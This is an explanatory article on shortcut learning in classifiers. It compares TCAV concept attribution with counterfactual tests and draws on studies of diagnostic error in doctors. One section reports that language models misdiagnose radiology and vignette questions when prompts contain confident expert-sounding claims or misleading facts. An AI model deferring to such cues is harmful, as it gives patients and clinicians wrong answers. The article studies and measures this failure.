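# Finding Shortcuts on Salient Cues: Concept Attribution Compared with Counterfactual Testing

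## Shortcuts, evidence and the two kinds of test

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model scores well by using a rule its developers did not intend, then makes errors when conditions change. It affects models that classify photographs and text, interpret medical scans, and map disaster damage from satellite images. Diagnosing a shortcut requires finding out which rule the model uses, since nobody wrote it down, and judging whether that rule is a mistake or a sensible use of evidence.

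Most of these models are classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as an X-ray film, and outputs a score for each of a fixed set of answers, such as "collapsed lung" and "no collapsed lung". Developers collect training data, a large set of inputs labelled with the right answers, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match those answers. They then check the model on a test set, usually a random part of the same collection held back from training. In deployment, when the model is used on new cases, those cases may come from other hospitals, cameras or patients, and their statistical patterns may differ from those in the training data. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift. A held-back test set cannot reveal the effects of a shift, because it has the same patterns as the training data.

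Researchers had long studied forms of this problem under separate names, such as "dataset bias", before *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave a unifying account of them as shortcuts. The paper's toy example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned position. At least three rules fitted the training pictures. The network could use shape, position, or the number of white pixels, which differed because the moons were smaller. Nothing in those pictures marked shape as the intended rule, and only pictures that broke the pattern could distinguish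 between the three.

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data but fails where the cue it uses no longer predicts the answer. The cue is often salient, meaning that it is a conspicuous feature of the input that strongly suggests one answer, whether or not it is relevant. Grass around a cow and a hospital's metal marker in the corner of an X-ray are both salient. Stripes are also salient, but they are excellent evidence of a zebra. Some shortcuts use features that no person would notice, such as the fine-grained, almost invisible image patterns that Geirhos and colleagues mention.

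The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes two ways that misleading cues get into training data. Some correlations exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water than landbirds. Others arise from how people collected the data, as when one photographer's signature appears on all the waterbird pictures and no others. The signature stops predicting the class once the pictures come from someone else, but water still predicts it fairly well almost everywhere and fails only on the exceptions, so relying on water is much harder to classify as a mistake. In either case, the training procedure does not inherently favor the intended rule, and a model tends to rely on the cue when it is simpler or less noisy than the real evidence.

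### Concept attribution and counterfactual testing

Concept attribution scores how much a concept, meaning a property that people can name, such as "striped" or "chest drain present", contributes to a model's output. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). An analyst who wants to know whether stripes matter to a model's "zebra" output collects perhaps thirty photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, and runs both sets through the model. The difference between the two sets' activations, the numbers that a neural network computes between input and output, gives a direction for "striped". The analyst then calculates, for pictures of zebras, whether a small push of the activations in that direction would raise the zebra output, and combines the results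 into one number for the whole class. The method requires access to the inside of the model, but nobody has to alter a picture.

A counterfactual test compares a model's outputs on two inputs that differ, as nearly as possible, only in the cue. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, illustrate it with a classifier whose training photographs often show cars and bicycles together. The tester edits the cars out of photographs that contain both and runs the model again. If the "bicycle" output hardly changes, the classifier does not use cars to recognise bicycles, however often the two appear together. Goyal and colleagues call the average change in output over many images the causal concept effect. They proposed this measure because a strong correlation in the data can lead explanation methods, including TCAV, to wrongly identify "car"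 as a reason for a "bicycle" prediction. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) also says that TCAV captures an association between concept and prediction, while the causal concept effect captures a causal relation. A weakness of the counterfactual test is that editing a car out of a picture may change other things in it too.

### Representation, reliance and warrant

Suppose a model for detecting collapsed lungs scores well, but a radiologist suspects that it uses chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to let air or fluid out of the chest. Three questions need separate answers: whether the model represents the drain internally, whether its output relies on the drain, and whether that reliance is warranted where people will use the model.

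A model represents a cue if its internal activations contain information about the cue, whether or not the model uses that information. Researchers usually check for this with a probe, a small second model trained to predict the cue from the activations. A model relies on a cue if the cue causally affects its output. A cue that leaves no trace in the activations cannot affect the output, so reliance requires representation. But a model can represent a cue without relying on it, and *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) explains why with coloured shapes. Each object has two measurements, and its colour depends on their sum and its shape on their difference. Anyone who has both measurements can work out the shape. A colour classifier also needs both, but it adds them up, and the sum carries no information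 about shape. The last layer of a neural network similarly computes weighted sums, so a probe attached just before it can recover information that does not affect the output.

The gap between what a model encodes and what it uses can be very large in practice. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined six image models on 230,697 chest films, measuring performance by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes recovered the patient's sex at 0.942, better than any other attribute, yet subtracting the trace of sex from the activations lowered detection of ten chest findings by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to recover, at 0.774, but removing it lowered detection by 0.018, the largest drop among 24 attributes. These drops measure reliance imperfectly, because subtracting heart failure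 also subtracts whatever accompanies it on a film, and because the subtraction covered only linear traces. A more flexible probe could still recover sex from what remained, at 0.97. Even so, the results show that finding information in a model is not enough to conclude that the model uses it.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, reached a similar result by intervening in training. They trained many versions of a chest X-ray model, varying how much information about the patient's age the activations held. Age and disease were correlated in the training data for some versions but not for others. Among versions from which a probe could recover age about equally well, the average disparity in performance per decade of the patient's age was 1.6% for those trained without the correlation and 47% for those trained with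 it.

A correlation in the training data is weaker evidence still. In MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs that either agree, contradict each other or do neither, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times higher when the word "never" appears. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, point out that this does not establish that a model trained on MNLI uses the word. They tested ten such patterns by editing them out of the sentences and recording the change in output. After training on the same data, the language model BERT relied on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six. Reliance therefore differs between trained models, and nobody can infer it from the dataset.

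Representation and reliance are facts about the model, so in principle a researcher can establish them with the model and enough suitable inputs. Warrant depends on how the cue is associated with the answer among future patients and on what the model is for, and the model does not contain that information.

### The same drain in two hospitals

An example with invented figures shows the difference. Developers train a model to detect collapsed lungs at a hospital where 10% of films are positive. A chest drain appears on 60% of the positive films and 6% of the negative ones, perhaps because some patients had a drain for another reason. A cue's likelihood ratio is its frequency among positive cases divided by its frequency among negative ones, so the drain's ratio is 60 divided by 6, or 10. A second hospital then adopts the model for films it takes when patients arrive, before any treatment.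 Again 10% are positive, but drains appear on only 3% of positive films and 2% of negative ones, a ratio of 1.5.

To get from the ratio to a probability, multiply the odds. A prior of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. At the training hospital a drain turns these into 10 to 9, a probability of 53%. At the second hospital it turns them into 1.5 to 9, which is 14%. Counting films gives the same answers:

| Per 1,000 films | Training hospital | Second hospital |
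|---|---|---|
| Positive films with a drain | 60 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Negative films with a drain | 54 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
| Likelihood ratio of a drain | 10 | 1.5 |
| Chance that a film with a drain is positive | 53% | 14% |
| Chance that a film without a drain is positive | 4.5% | 9.9% |

Suppose the model has learned the first hospital's ratio correctly. A drain then multiplies its odds by 10 at both hospitals, because the model is the same. A probe detects the drain equally well in both places, and a counterfactual test that adds a drain to otherwise similar films shows the same rise in output. Every measurement of representation and reliance is therefore the same at both hospitals, but the evidence supports this rise only at the first. At the second, the rise in odds is nearly seven times too large.

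Underestimating the risk for patients without a drain is probably worse than the false positives. A model that relied on the drain alone would give each film without one a 4.5% chance of being positive. At the second hospital, that implies about 44 positive films among the 979 without a drain, but there are 97. The patients in those 97 films have an untreated collapsed lung, and the model would give them too low a probability of having one because they have no drain.

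This suggests that a model's reliance on a cue is legitimate when the task permits using the cue and the weight the model gives it matches what it adds to the other evidence in the input, among the cases for which people will use the model. Cues overlap, so if the edge of the collapsed lung is plain on the film, a drain adds little, whatever its ratio across all films. The match will never be exact, and how large a mismatch is tolerable depends on how much harm the errors do.

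### Cues that are sometimes evidence

A hospital's marker on a film is easy to call a shortcut because it is not a sign of disease. Context is harder to judge because it can be real evidence. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*, studied nine models that grade building damage from images taken before and after a disaster. Damage comes in clusters, so the state of neighbouring houses is evidence about a house. In xBD, the field's main benchmark, only 3.6% of test buildings differ clearly in damage from their surroundings. When Guo and colleagues moved intact buildings, pixels unchanged, into damaged neighbourhoods, the models called 73–87% of them damaged for disasters other than floods. The models also missed a third to half of the damaged buildings that stood among intact ones, again giving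 the surroundings more weight than the building itself.

How much harm a model does by relying on a building's surroundings depends on the disaster. In the non-flood events of xBD, 10% of damaged buildings have mostly intact surroundings. In the Turkish town of İslahiye after the 2023 earthquakes, the figure was 43%, so a model that relies on the surroundings has far more chances to go wrong there than its benchmark score would suggest. But in floods, the surroundings are part of the correct answer, because the benchmark's grading scale counts water around a building as damage.

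A cue's reliability can change from one minute to the next. Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Reliability*, give the example of a self-driving car that uses the speed of the car in the next lane as a cue. If that car brakes at a pedestrian crossing, it may be stopping for somebody the self-driving car cannot detect, so the self-driving car should stop too. If it slows down to turn left, its speed is irrelevant to a car going straight on. A likelihood ratio averaged over all roads would be wrong in both situations. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that a fixed division of features into spurious and reliable ones is often unrealistic. Their method needs people to mark, for a small share of the training examples, which features matter in that situation.

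The chest drain belongs to a different group, cues that treatment produces. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the documented shortcuts in medical imaging, as a proxy for a collapsed lung. Doctors insert the drain because they have found the collapsed lung, so the correlation is not an accident of data collection. The ratio may be high at every hospital that treats the condition, and a test on another hospital's films could easily miss the problem. The drain is unsuitable evidence because the model is supposed to help patients whom nobody has diagnosed yet, and they have no drain for that condition. It would be good evidence if the job were to sort an archive of old films by diagnosis.

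A model can also give a valid cue too much weight. Age raises the risk of many diseases, so it is reasonable for a model to use age in proportion to that risk. Brown and colleagues describe two ways such a model can still fail. The relation between age and disease may be different at deployment, or the model may weight age so heavily that it neglects more direct clinical signs, which amounts to stereotyping. They therefore reject the usual assumption that any effect of such an attribute is a shortcut. They count an effect as a shortcut if it makes performance less equal between groups without considerably improving overall performance, and they leave the user to define "considerably".

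A model can show the signs of a shortcut without relying much on it, as Brown and colleagues' skin-disease model seems to do. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients, the model's activations held plenty of information about age, and the model missed acne more often in older people. But when the researchers varied the amount of age information in the model, the disparity in missed cases did not change systematically (p = 0.07). A result that close to the conventional threshold of 0.05 does not rule out a small effect, but age information seems not to have been the main cause.

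### Who decides that a cue is spurious

Researchers call a correlation spurious when they think a model should not use it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* formally defines a correlation as spurious if it links the answer to a feature that is not relevant to the task as intended, so whether a correlation is spurious explicitly depends on what people intend. Somebody who wanted to sort the same bird photographs by habitat would treat the water as relevant and the bird's own features as the spurious cue.

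Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined researchers' grounds for calling a correlation spurious. In statistics the term means that the correlation is not causal, but only 12 of the 287 papers in their sample (4%) used a causal definition. The most common ground, given in 44% of papers, was that the correlation would not hold on new data. Others were that it was irrelevant to the task (36%), that it caused harm (28%), or that a human would not use it (18%), and some papers gave more than one. Bell and Wang's sharpest criticism is that researchers who appeal to new data rarely specify which data they mean. No correlation holds in every conceivable population, so the claim that one will fail on new data is indefinite until they do. In the two-hospital example, whether "a drain predicts a collapsed lung" is spurious depends on which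 hospital the new data come from.

The grounds can also conflict. Online comments that mention certain minority groups are abusive more often than average because those groups are often targeted. This correlation is stable and would hold in new data, but a filter that relies on it will block innocent comments by and about the same people. An operator can therefore have good reason to forbid a cue even when it has a high likelihood ratio at deployment, so the ratio alone cannot determine whether using the cue is legitimate.

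Statistics alone cannot determine which correlations count as shortcuts. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that nearly every individual feature in language data correlates with the label, so only domain knowledge can identify the correlations that threaten a model's robustness. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, make the same point about images, noting that it takes domain expertise to judge that a hospital tag on a hand X-ray has no bearing on the patient's age. For medical models, Brown and colleagues recommend consulting patient groups as well as subject experts.

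For the drain, the expert would be a radiologist or chest physician who knows why drains appear on films and at what stage of care. The second hospital's staff could work out the two percentages by counting drains on their own films, without running the model. They would need a lot of films. If one film in ten is positive and 3% of positive films show a drain, a sample of 1,000 would contain about three positive films with a drain, far too few to estimate the ratio reliably.

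## What studies of diagnostic error say about salient cues

Doctors also see conspicuous findings that point to the wrong diagnosis, and medical researchers have studied the resulting mistakes since at least the 1980s. Some researchers review cases that went wrong and classify the causes. Others add or remove one finding in a written case and count how many doctors misdiagnose it, which is a counterfactual test with a doctor in place of the model. Most of the terms for these mistakes come from the reviews, but the experiments give much better evidence that a particular cue caused an error.

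### Classifying errors after the fact

Kassirer and Kopelman (1989), in *Cognitive errors in diagnosis*, analysed 40 consecutive transcripts of problem-solving exercises and sorted the errors by the step of diagnosis at which they occurred. In 2003 the emergency physician Pat Croskerry instead listed about thirty cognitive biases, tendencies of thought that can cause a doctor to make mistakes. Psychologists had first described many of them in everyday judgement.

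*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) examined 100 diagnostic errors in real patients, 90 of which involved injury, including 33 deaths. It drew on medical records and, where possible, interviews with the doctors. System faults, such as poor communication, contributed to 65% of the errors, and cognitive faults to 74%. The cognitive faults involved knowledge, data gathering, or synthesis, which means combining the findings into a diagnosis. Faulty synthesis was the most common, and inadequate knowledge was uncommon. Excluding seven cases in which nobody was at fault, the study found 5.9 contributing factors per case, so a single label for an error is likely to omit most of its causes.

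Four of the terms in these taxonomies bear directly on salient cues:

- **Anchoring** is relying too heavily on the first information about a case, despite later information that contradicts it.
- **Premature closure** is failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. It was the most common single cause in Graber's cases.
- **Availability bias** is judging a diagnosis likely because examples of it come easily to mind, perhaps because the doctor saw a similar patient last week.
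- **Faulty context generation**, as *Diagnostic errors by medical students* defines it, is a lack of awareness of relevant aspects of the case.

Anchoring and premature closure overlap. A doctor who reads that a patient's father had an ulcer, settles on an ulcer and looks no further has done both.

In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, Frey, Braun and colleagues (2023) gave 24 physicians, none of them an endocrinologist, five simulated cases on a website that logged which test results each physician opened and for how long. The physicians then had to name a diagnosis and explain it. They got 52 of 111 diagnoses wrong, but this rate is a poor guide to ordinary practice because the researchers had picked the five cases that caused the most errors in a pilot.

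Misidentification, or mistaking one disease for a related one, accounted for 12 of the 52 errors. Faulty context generation accounted for 11, premature closure for 9 and lack of knowledge for 8. In the other 12, physicians drew wrong conclusions from what they knew (6), gave a finding too much or too little weight (5) or misread a test (1). Without opening any laboratory or imaging result, one physician diagnosed migraine in a patient whose adrenal glands were producing too much of the hormone aldosterone. Physicians' median confidence was 8 out of 10 for both correct and incorrect diagnoses.

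The wrong answers were mostly very common diseases. Of the 13 physicians who missed the aldosterone disorder, 8 diagnosed ordinary high blood pressure. That guess is usually right, because the disorder affects only about 3–13% of patients with high blood pressure in primary care. But like a shortcut, it fails for patients whose test results contradict it.

### Changing one finding

In *Why Do Doctors Make Mistakes?* (2014), Sílvia Mamede and colleagues in Rotterdam tested the effect of salient distracting features, which are findings that are unrelated to the patient's actual problem but grab a doctor's attention because they are strongly associated with one disease. One of their short written cases described a patient with stomach cancer. Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede recount in *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* (2024) that the altered versions added that the patient smoked,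 had long taken anti-inflammatory drugs for osteoarthritis, and had a father with a stomach ulcer. Some doctors then diagnosed a peptic ulcer.

Seventy-two residents (qualified doctors training in internal medicine) each diagnosed 12 cases, six simple and six complex. A third of the cases had no distracting feature, a third had one near the beginning and a third had one near the end. On complex cases, the residents were right 43% of the time without the feature, 36% with it near the end and 18% with it near the beginning. The difference between 43% and 36% was not statistically significant.

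The fall in accuracy does not by itself prove that residents gave the cue too much weight. Anti-inflammatory drugs do cause ulcers, so a history of taking them is real evidence. The researchers deliberately chose patients in whom such evidence misleads, and even a doctor who weighted every finding correctly would do worse on those patients. The effect of position is stronger evidence of error, because a family history of ulcers is equally informative wherever it appears in the text. The residents were half as accurate when the distracting feature came first, so they must have misjudged it in at least one of the two positions.

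A doctor cannot diagnose the same case twice with a fresh mind, so the experiment had to compare residents who read different versions. A model can be run on both. A clinician can at best imagine the other version, and Patient Safety Solutions' *Diagnostic Error* (2014) recommends asking "would I be thinking differently if {blank} was not present?" The neurologist who wrote it had developed a weak left leg and suspected ALS, which had killed his father. The cause was an arthritic hip. His family history made ALS reasonable to suspect, and a normal nerve and muscle test removed that suspicion. But he then fixed on a second conspicuous finding, an ossified muscle in his thigh, and doubted the surgeon who correctly blamed the hip.

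*How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* (Mason, Locke and colleagues, 2020) reviews an experiment in which 180 physicians first made a diagnosis from a patient's history and then received the results of a physical examination. Accuracy dropped significantly when the examination pointed to a different disease than the history did. This comes close to a direct test of premature closure, since the physicians had the contradicting evidence.

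A distraction can also lead to a wrong diagnosis without suggesting any disease. In *Why patients' disruptive behaviours impair diagnostic reasoning* (2016), 74 residents diagnosed eight vignettes that were identical except for whether the patient's behaviour was neutral or difficult. Accuracy was 51% for the neutral patients and 41% for the difficult ones. Mason and colleagues report that when the patient was difficult, the residents remembered fewer clinical findings and more of the behaviour, which suggests that the behaviour drew their attention away from the illness. But in another experiment in the same review, photographs that made patients look "poor and dirty" or "rich and clean" did not change the accuracy of 46 physicians.

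Availability bias requires a different manipulation, because the cue is something the doctor saw before the case began. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, ran a randomised trial with 91 residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals. It had three phases:

1. Each resident spent two hours on cases involving either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. For each case they listed the findings for and against several diagnoses, picked out those that distinguished between them, and compared their answers with experts'.
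2. A week later, in what looked like a separate study, each resident judged a case of either inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea, or viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice.
3. They then diagnosed six new cases. Three resembled the bowel disease and three resembled hepatitis, but all had other causes.

When cases resembled the disease they had just seen, residents who had trained on that group of diseases scored 0.40 out of 1, and those who had trained on the other group scored 0.24. When cases resembled the disease they had not just seen, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly (0.36 and 0.41). The training therefore seems to have protected residents against the bias without making them better at diagnosis in general. The confidence interval for the 0.16 difference ran from 0.05 to 0.27, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

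Mamede and colleagues also counted how often residents gave the specific wrong diagnosis that the earlier case suggested. Residents without the relevant training gave that diagnosis 0.60 times per three cases after seeing the disease and 0.25 times otherwise. This count is more informative than accuracy because it distinguishes doctors who followed the cue from doctors who merely found the case hard. The same count would be useful for any model that chooses among several answers.

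### The same tests on language models

Schmidt and colleagues gave ChatGPT the 42 vignettes from five of these experiments, with the same instructions the residents had received, and compared its accuracy with that of the 265 residents who took part. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses without and with each cue.

| Cue | Residents | ChatGPT 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting feature at the beginning | 54 → 39 | 58 → 25 |
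| Distracting feature at the end | 54 → 44 | 58 → 34 |
| Disruptive patient, first experiment | 64 → 54 | 67 → 50 |
| Disruptive patient, second experiment | 51 → 41 | 63 → 50 |
| Similar-looking case seen earlier | 55 → 39 | 75 → 75 |
| Encyclopedia page on a similar disease read earlier | 70 → 56 | 50 → 50 |

When the cue was part of the case, ChatGPT 4.0's accuracy fell by an average of 21 percentage points, the residents' by 12, and the older ChatGPT 3.5's by 9. The experiments included too few cases to conclude that ChatGPT 4.0 was more susceptible than doctors. Its fall from 63% to 50% in the second experiment on disruptive patients was a difference of one vignette out of eight, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between its results and the residents' in any of these three experiments. Both models are also old now.

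When the cue came before the case, ChatGPT's accuracy did not change. Schmidt and colleagues tried to provoke the bias by asking the model to keep the earlier cases in mind, and then by asking whether the new cases resembled them, but it still gave the unbiased diagnoses. They suggest that ChatGPT is affected only by information it treats as part of the case.

Later evidence casts doubt on that explanation as a general rule, because a remark about the answer can mislead a language model too. The Radiological Society of North America's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* describes a 2026 study in which Nicholas Dietrich and colleagues at the University of Toronto tested ten models on 400 radiology exam questions, half of which included images. The researchers asked each four-option question once plainly and three times with misleading wording. One version added a confident, expert-sounding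 statement, another suggested that the more sophisticated answer was preferable, and a third introduced a salient but misleading fact.

| Wording | Correct, text only | Correct, with images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| Expert-sounding statement | 63.7% | 14.6% |
| Preference for the sophisticated answer | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| Misleading fact | 80.4% | 19.9% |

On text questions, the expert-sounding statement lowered the models' accuracy by 21.1 points, and the misleading fact lowered it by only 4.4. Dietrich's explanation is that training rewards models for following confident phrasing, but the experiment did not test this. The ranking may also depend on how strongly each prompt happened to favour a wrong answer, since the strength of a statement and the strength of a fact can't be measured on the same scale. With images, all three wordings pushed accuracy below the 25% expected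 from random guessing. Models that were merely confused would have scored about that much, so they were probably following the prompts to particular wrong answers, even with the image available.

Deferring to an expert is often sensible, so an expert's opinion is another cue that provides real evidence but can mislead. Human doctors have shown mixed results on a similar test. In one experiment that Mason and colleagues review, 24 physicians found it harder to reject a wrong suggested diagnosis than to accept a right one, but in another, with 38 physicians, the suggestion did not affect performance.

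Warnings raised the radiology models' accuracy but did not fully restore it. Telling the models to identify and disregard misleading cues before answering raised accuracy by 5.6 points on text questions and 15.8 on image questions. Showing them one example of a biased prompt that led to an error raised it by 4.0 points on text questions and 24.9 on image questions. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, six models also lost accuracy when simulated patients voiced biased beliefs, though ordinary conversation changed it by at most six points.

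### From error types to measurements

The medical terms are most useful for machine learning when they suggest a test. Each of the following errors has a rough counterpart in a model, which a tester can look for without guessing how the model reached its answer.

| Error in a doctor | Corresponding failure in a model | Measurement that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | The first cue in a text gets extra weight because it comes first | Change in output when the same cue moves from the beginning to the end |
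| Premature closure | The cue settles the answer and other evidence hardly matters | Error rate when the cue is present and other evidence contradicts it, compared with the same cases without the cue |
| Availability bias | The model favours answers that were common in training or appeared earlier in the prompt | How often its wrong answers are that particular answer, with and without the earlier example |
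| Faulty context generation | The model misses a fact that changes what the cue means, such as whether treatment has begun | Change in the cue's effect when that fact changes |
| Overestimating a finding | The cue shifts the output more than the evidence supports | The cue's effect on the predicted odds, compared with its likelihood ratio among future cases |
| Deference to a wrong suggestion | The model repeats an answer that the user proposes | Accuracy with a right suggestion, a wrong one and none |
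| Lack of knowledge | The model cannot recognise the disease even without distraction | Error rate on the same cases with the cue removed |

The comparison with cue-free cases matters because hard cases produce errors even without the cue. Mamede's residents misdiagnosed 82% of complex cases when a distracting feature came first and 57% without one, so the feature accounts for 25 of the 82 percentage points. The equivalent test for the chest-drain model would compare its errors on films with a drain but no collapsed lung with its errors on the same films with the drain edited out. Machine-learning researchers often report a simpler measure, worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the subgroup where it performs worst. The cue often points to the wrong answer in that subgroup. Worst-group accuracy measures how often the model errs there, but not how many of those errors the cue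 causes.

Some rows do not apply to every kind of model. An ordinary image classifier receives the whole film at once, so no finding comes first and anchoring in the literal sense cannot occur. It also does not decide whether to order another test, so the only part of premature closure that applies to it is failing to give contradicting evidence enough weight.

### Where the analogy fails

The error labels are much less reliable than the experiments. Doctors reason quickly and rarely write down the steps, as *Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019) notes, so reviewers have to reconstruct them. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (2017), Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues asked 37 physicians to read eight case workups and mark which biases from a list were present. The outcome implied a correct diagnosis in half the cases and a wrong one in the other half. The physicians reported 1.75 biases per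 case when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. Their agreement about individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The outcome was itself a salient cue, and the reviewers relied on it. Frey's two raters agreed far more closely, scoring 0.79 on the same kind of scale, probably because they had the physicians' own explanations and had to choose one main cause for each known error. But their agreement does not show that they chose the right cause, and they also knew which diagnoses were wrong. Concept attribution avoids part of this problem because a fixed calculation produces the score whether or not the analyst knows the outcome. Hindsight can still affect which concepts the analyst chooses to test, especially after a conspicuous failure.

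Researchers also disagree about whether bias explains most diagnostic errors. *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, by Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues, gives knowledge the central role in diagnostic expertise and questions the common view that biases are the root cause of error. *Teaching Critical Thinking* defends bias as a cause against an earlier article by Norman and others. Graber's finding that inadequate knowledge was uncommon supports the bias explanation, as does Frey's figure of 8 errors in 52, but both depend on labels assigned after the error.

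Experiments on speed give some support to Norman's side. If hasty intuition caused most errors, more time should prevent them. Mason and colleagues describe three experiments on time pressure. One, with 42 physicians, found that pressure lowered accuracy, but two larger ones, with about 200 physicians each, found no significant difference between fast and slow conditions. Mamede and colleagues report that courses on recognising biases have made doctors more aware of them but have largely failed to improve their diagnoses. Their own training, which taught residents the findings that distinguish similar diseases, did improve diagnoses.

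That trial suggests that the two explanations are compatible and that a misleading cue does the most harm when a doctor does not know the findings that would expose it. Similarly, a chest X-ray classifier might rely on the drain because it never learned to recognise the edge of a collapsed lung. If a developer then removed the drain's influence, the model could hardly detect the disease. Testing the model on positive films with the drain edited out would reveal this before the developer made the change.

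Mason and colleagues warn that a small number of research groups did most of the human studies, usually with written or simulated cases and often with inexperienced doctors. Mamede and Schmidt, two of the three researchers who compared ChatGPT with residents, also ran the experiments that supplied the vignettes.

A model and a doctor may make the same error for different reasons. Residents remembered fewer clinical findings when a patient was disruptive, so distraction plausibly explains their mistakes. ChatGPT, however, had the whole vignette available as it answered. Schmidt and colleagues conjecture that it treated the disruptive behaviour as a symptom, which would be a misreading of the evidence rather than a lapse of attention. The fall in accuracy is compatible with either explanation, but checking whether the wrong answers were diseases that cause aggression or distrust could help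 distinguish them.

Models also make errors that the medical taxonomies were not designed to cover. In *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested the language model GPT-5.2 on 193 questions from a British postgraduate medical exam, asking each question three times in each of two modes. The faster mode answered 94.8% correctly and the slower one 97.2%, with 46 errors in total. Two reviewers classified the errors using a list of biases extended with several kinds of hallucination, in which a model invents facts, contradicts the question or reasons incoherently. The faster mode's errors were concentrated in availability bias and in answers that contradicted or misread the question.

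In doctors, "availability bias" means overrating a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind, and experimenters can produce it by showing a similar case beforehand. Diyasena and colleagues use the term differently, for a model that overrates a diagnosis because it is familiar or "likely over-represented" in the training data. Their reviewers could not inspect that data. They inferred the cause from the model's written explanation while able to see the official answer, and a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer.

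## How concept attribution scores a cue

Concept attribution methods differ in what the analyst must supply and in the kind of number they return. The number can be a sensitivity (as in TCAV), a weight or an estimated effect on the output.

### TCAV step by step

For the chest-drain model, the full procedure is as follows:

1. Collect films that show a drain, and a comparison set of random films. Neither set has to come from the model's training data.
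2. Choose a layer of the network, run both sets through the model and record the activations at that layer. Each film becomes a list of numbers, or a point in a space with one dimension per unit.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of points. Its boundary is a flat surface, or a straight line if the layer has only two units.
4. Take the vector at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the drain films, and scale it to length 1. This is the concept activation vector (CAV).
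5. For each film labelled "collapsed lung", calculate how fast the model's collapsed-lung output would change if the activations moved along the CAV.
6. Count the share of those films for which the output would rise. This is the TCAV score.

To write this as a formula, let $a(x)$ be the activations for input $x$ at the chosen layer, and let $h_k(a)$ be the output for class $k$ that the rest of the model computes from them. The output here is the logit, the raw score before the model converts it into a probability. If $v$ is the CAV, the rate of change along it is the directional derivative

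$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(a(x) + \epsilon v) - h_k(a(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v$$

The gradient $\nabla h_k$ lists how steeply the output rises with each unit's activation. Multiplying each slope by the matching entry of $v$ and adding up the products gives $S(x)$. If $X_k$ is the set of inputs labelled $k$, then

$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

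### A case with two units

Suppose the layer has only two units, with activations $a_1$ and $a_2$. Three films with a drain are at (5, 4), (6, 4) and (4, 6), and three without one are at (1, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 0). The line that separates the groups with the widest margin runs halfway between the closest pair, (5, 4) and (1, 1), perpendicular to the line joining them. Dividing the difference between those two points, (4, 3), by its length, 5, gives the CAV, (0.8, 0.6).

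Suppose also that the rest of the model computes the collapsed-lung output as $6a_1 - a_1^2 + a_2$. The gradient is then $(6 - 2a_1, 1)$. Five films labelled "collapsed lung" give these results:

| Activations | Gradient | Derivative along the CAV |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (4, 1) | 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.8 |
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 2.2 |
| (2, 3) | (2, 1) | 2.2 |
| (3, 2) | (0, 1) | 0.6 |
| (4, 1) | (−2, 1) | −1.0 |

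Four of the five derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. It would still be 0.8 if all the derivatives were a thousand times smaller, because the score depends only on their signs. Kim and colleagues mention that an analyst could use a measure that also reflects their sizes.

A derivative also describes only the effect of a very small push. The film at (2, 1) has an output of 9 and a derivative of +2.2, so a slight push along the CAV would raise its output. But moving it 5 units, the distance between the closest films with and without a drain, would take it to (6, 4) and lower its output to 4. A TCAV score of 0.8 means that a slight push towards "drain" would raise the output for 80% of the films. It does not measure how the output would change if a drain actually appeared on them.

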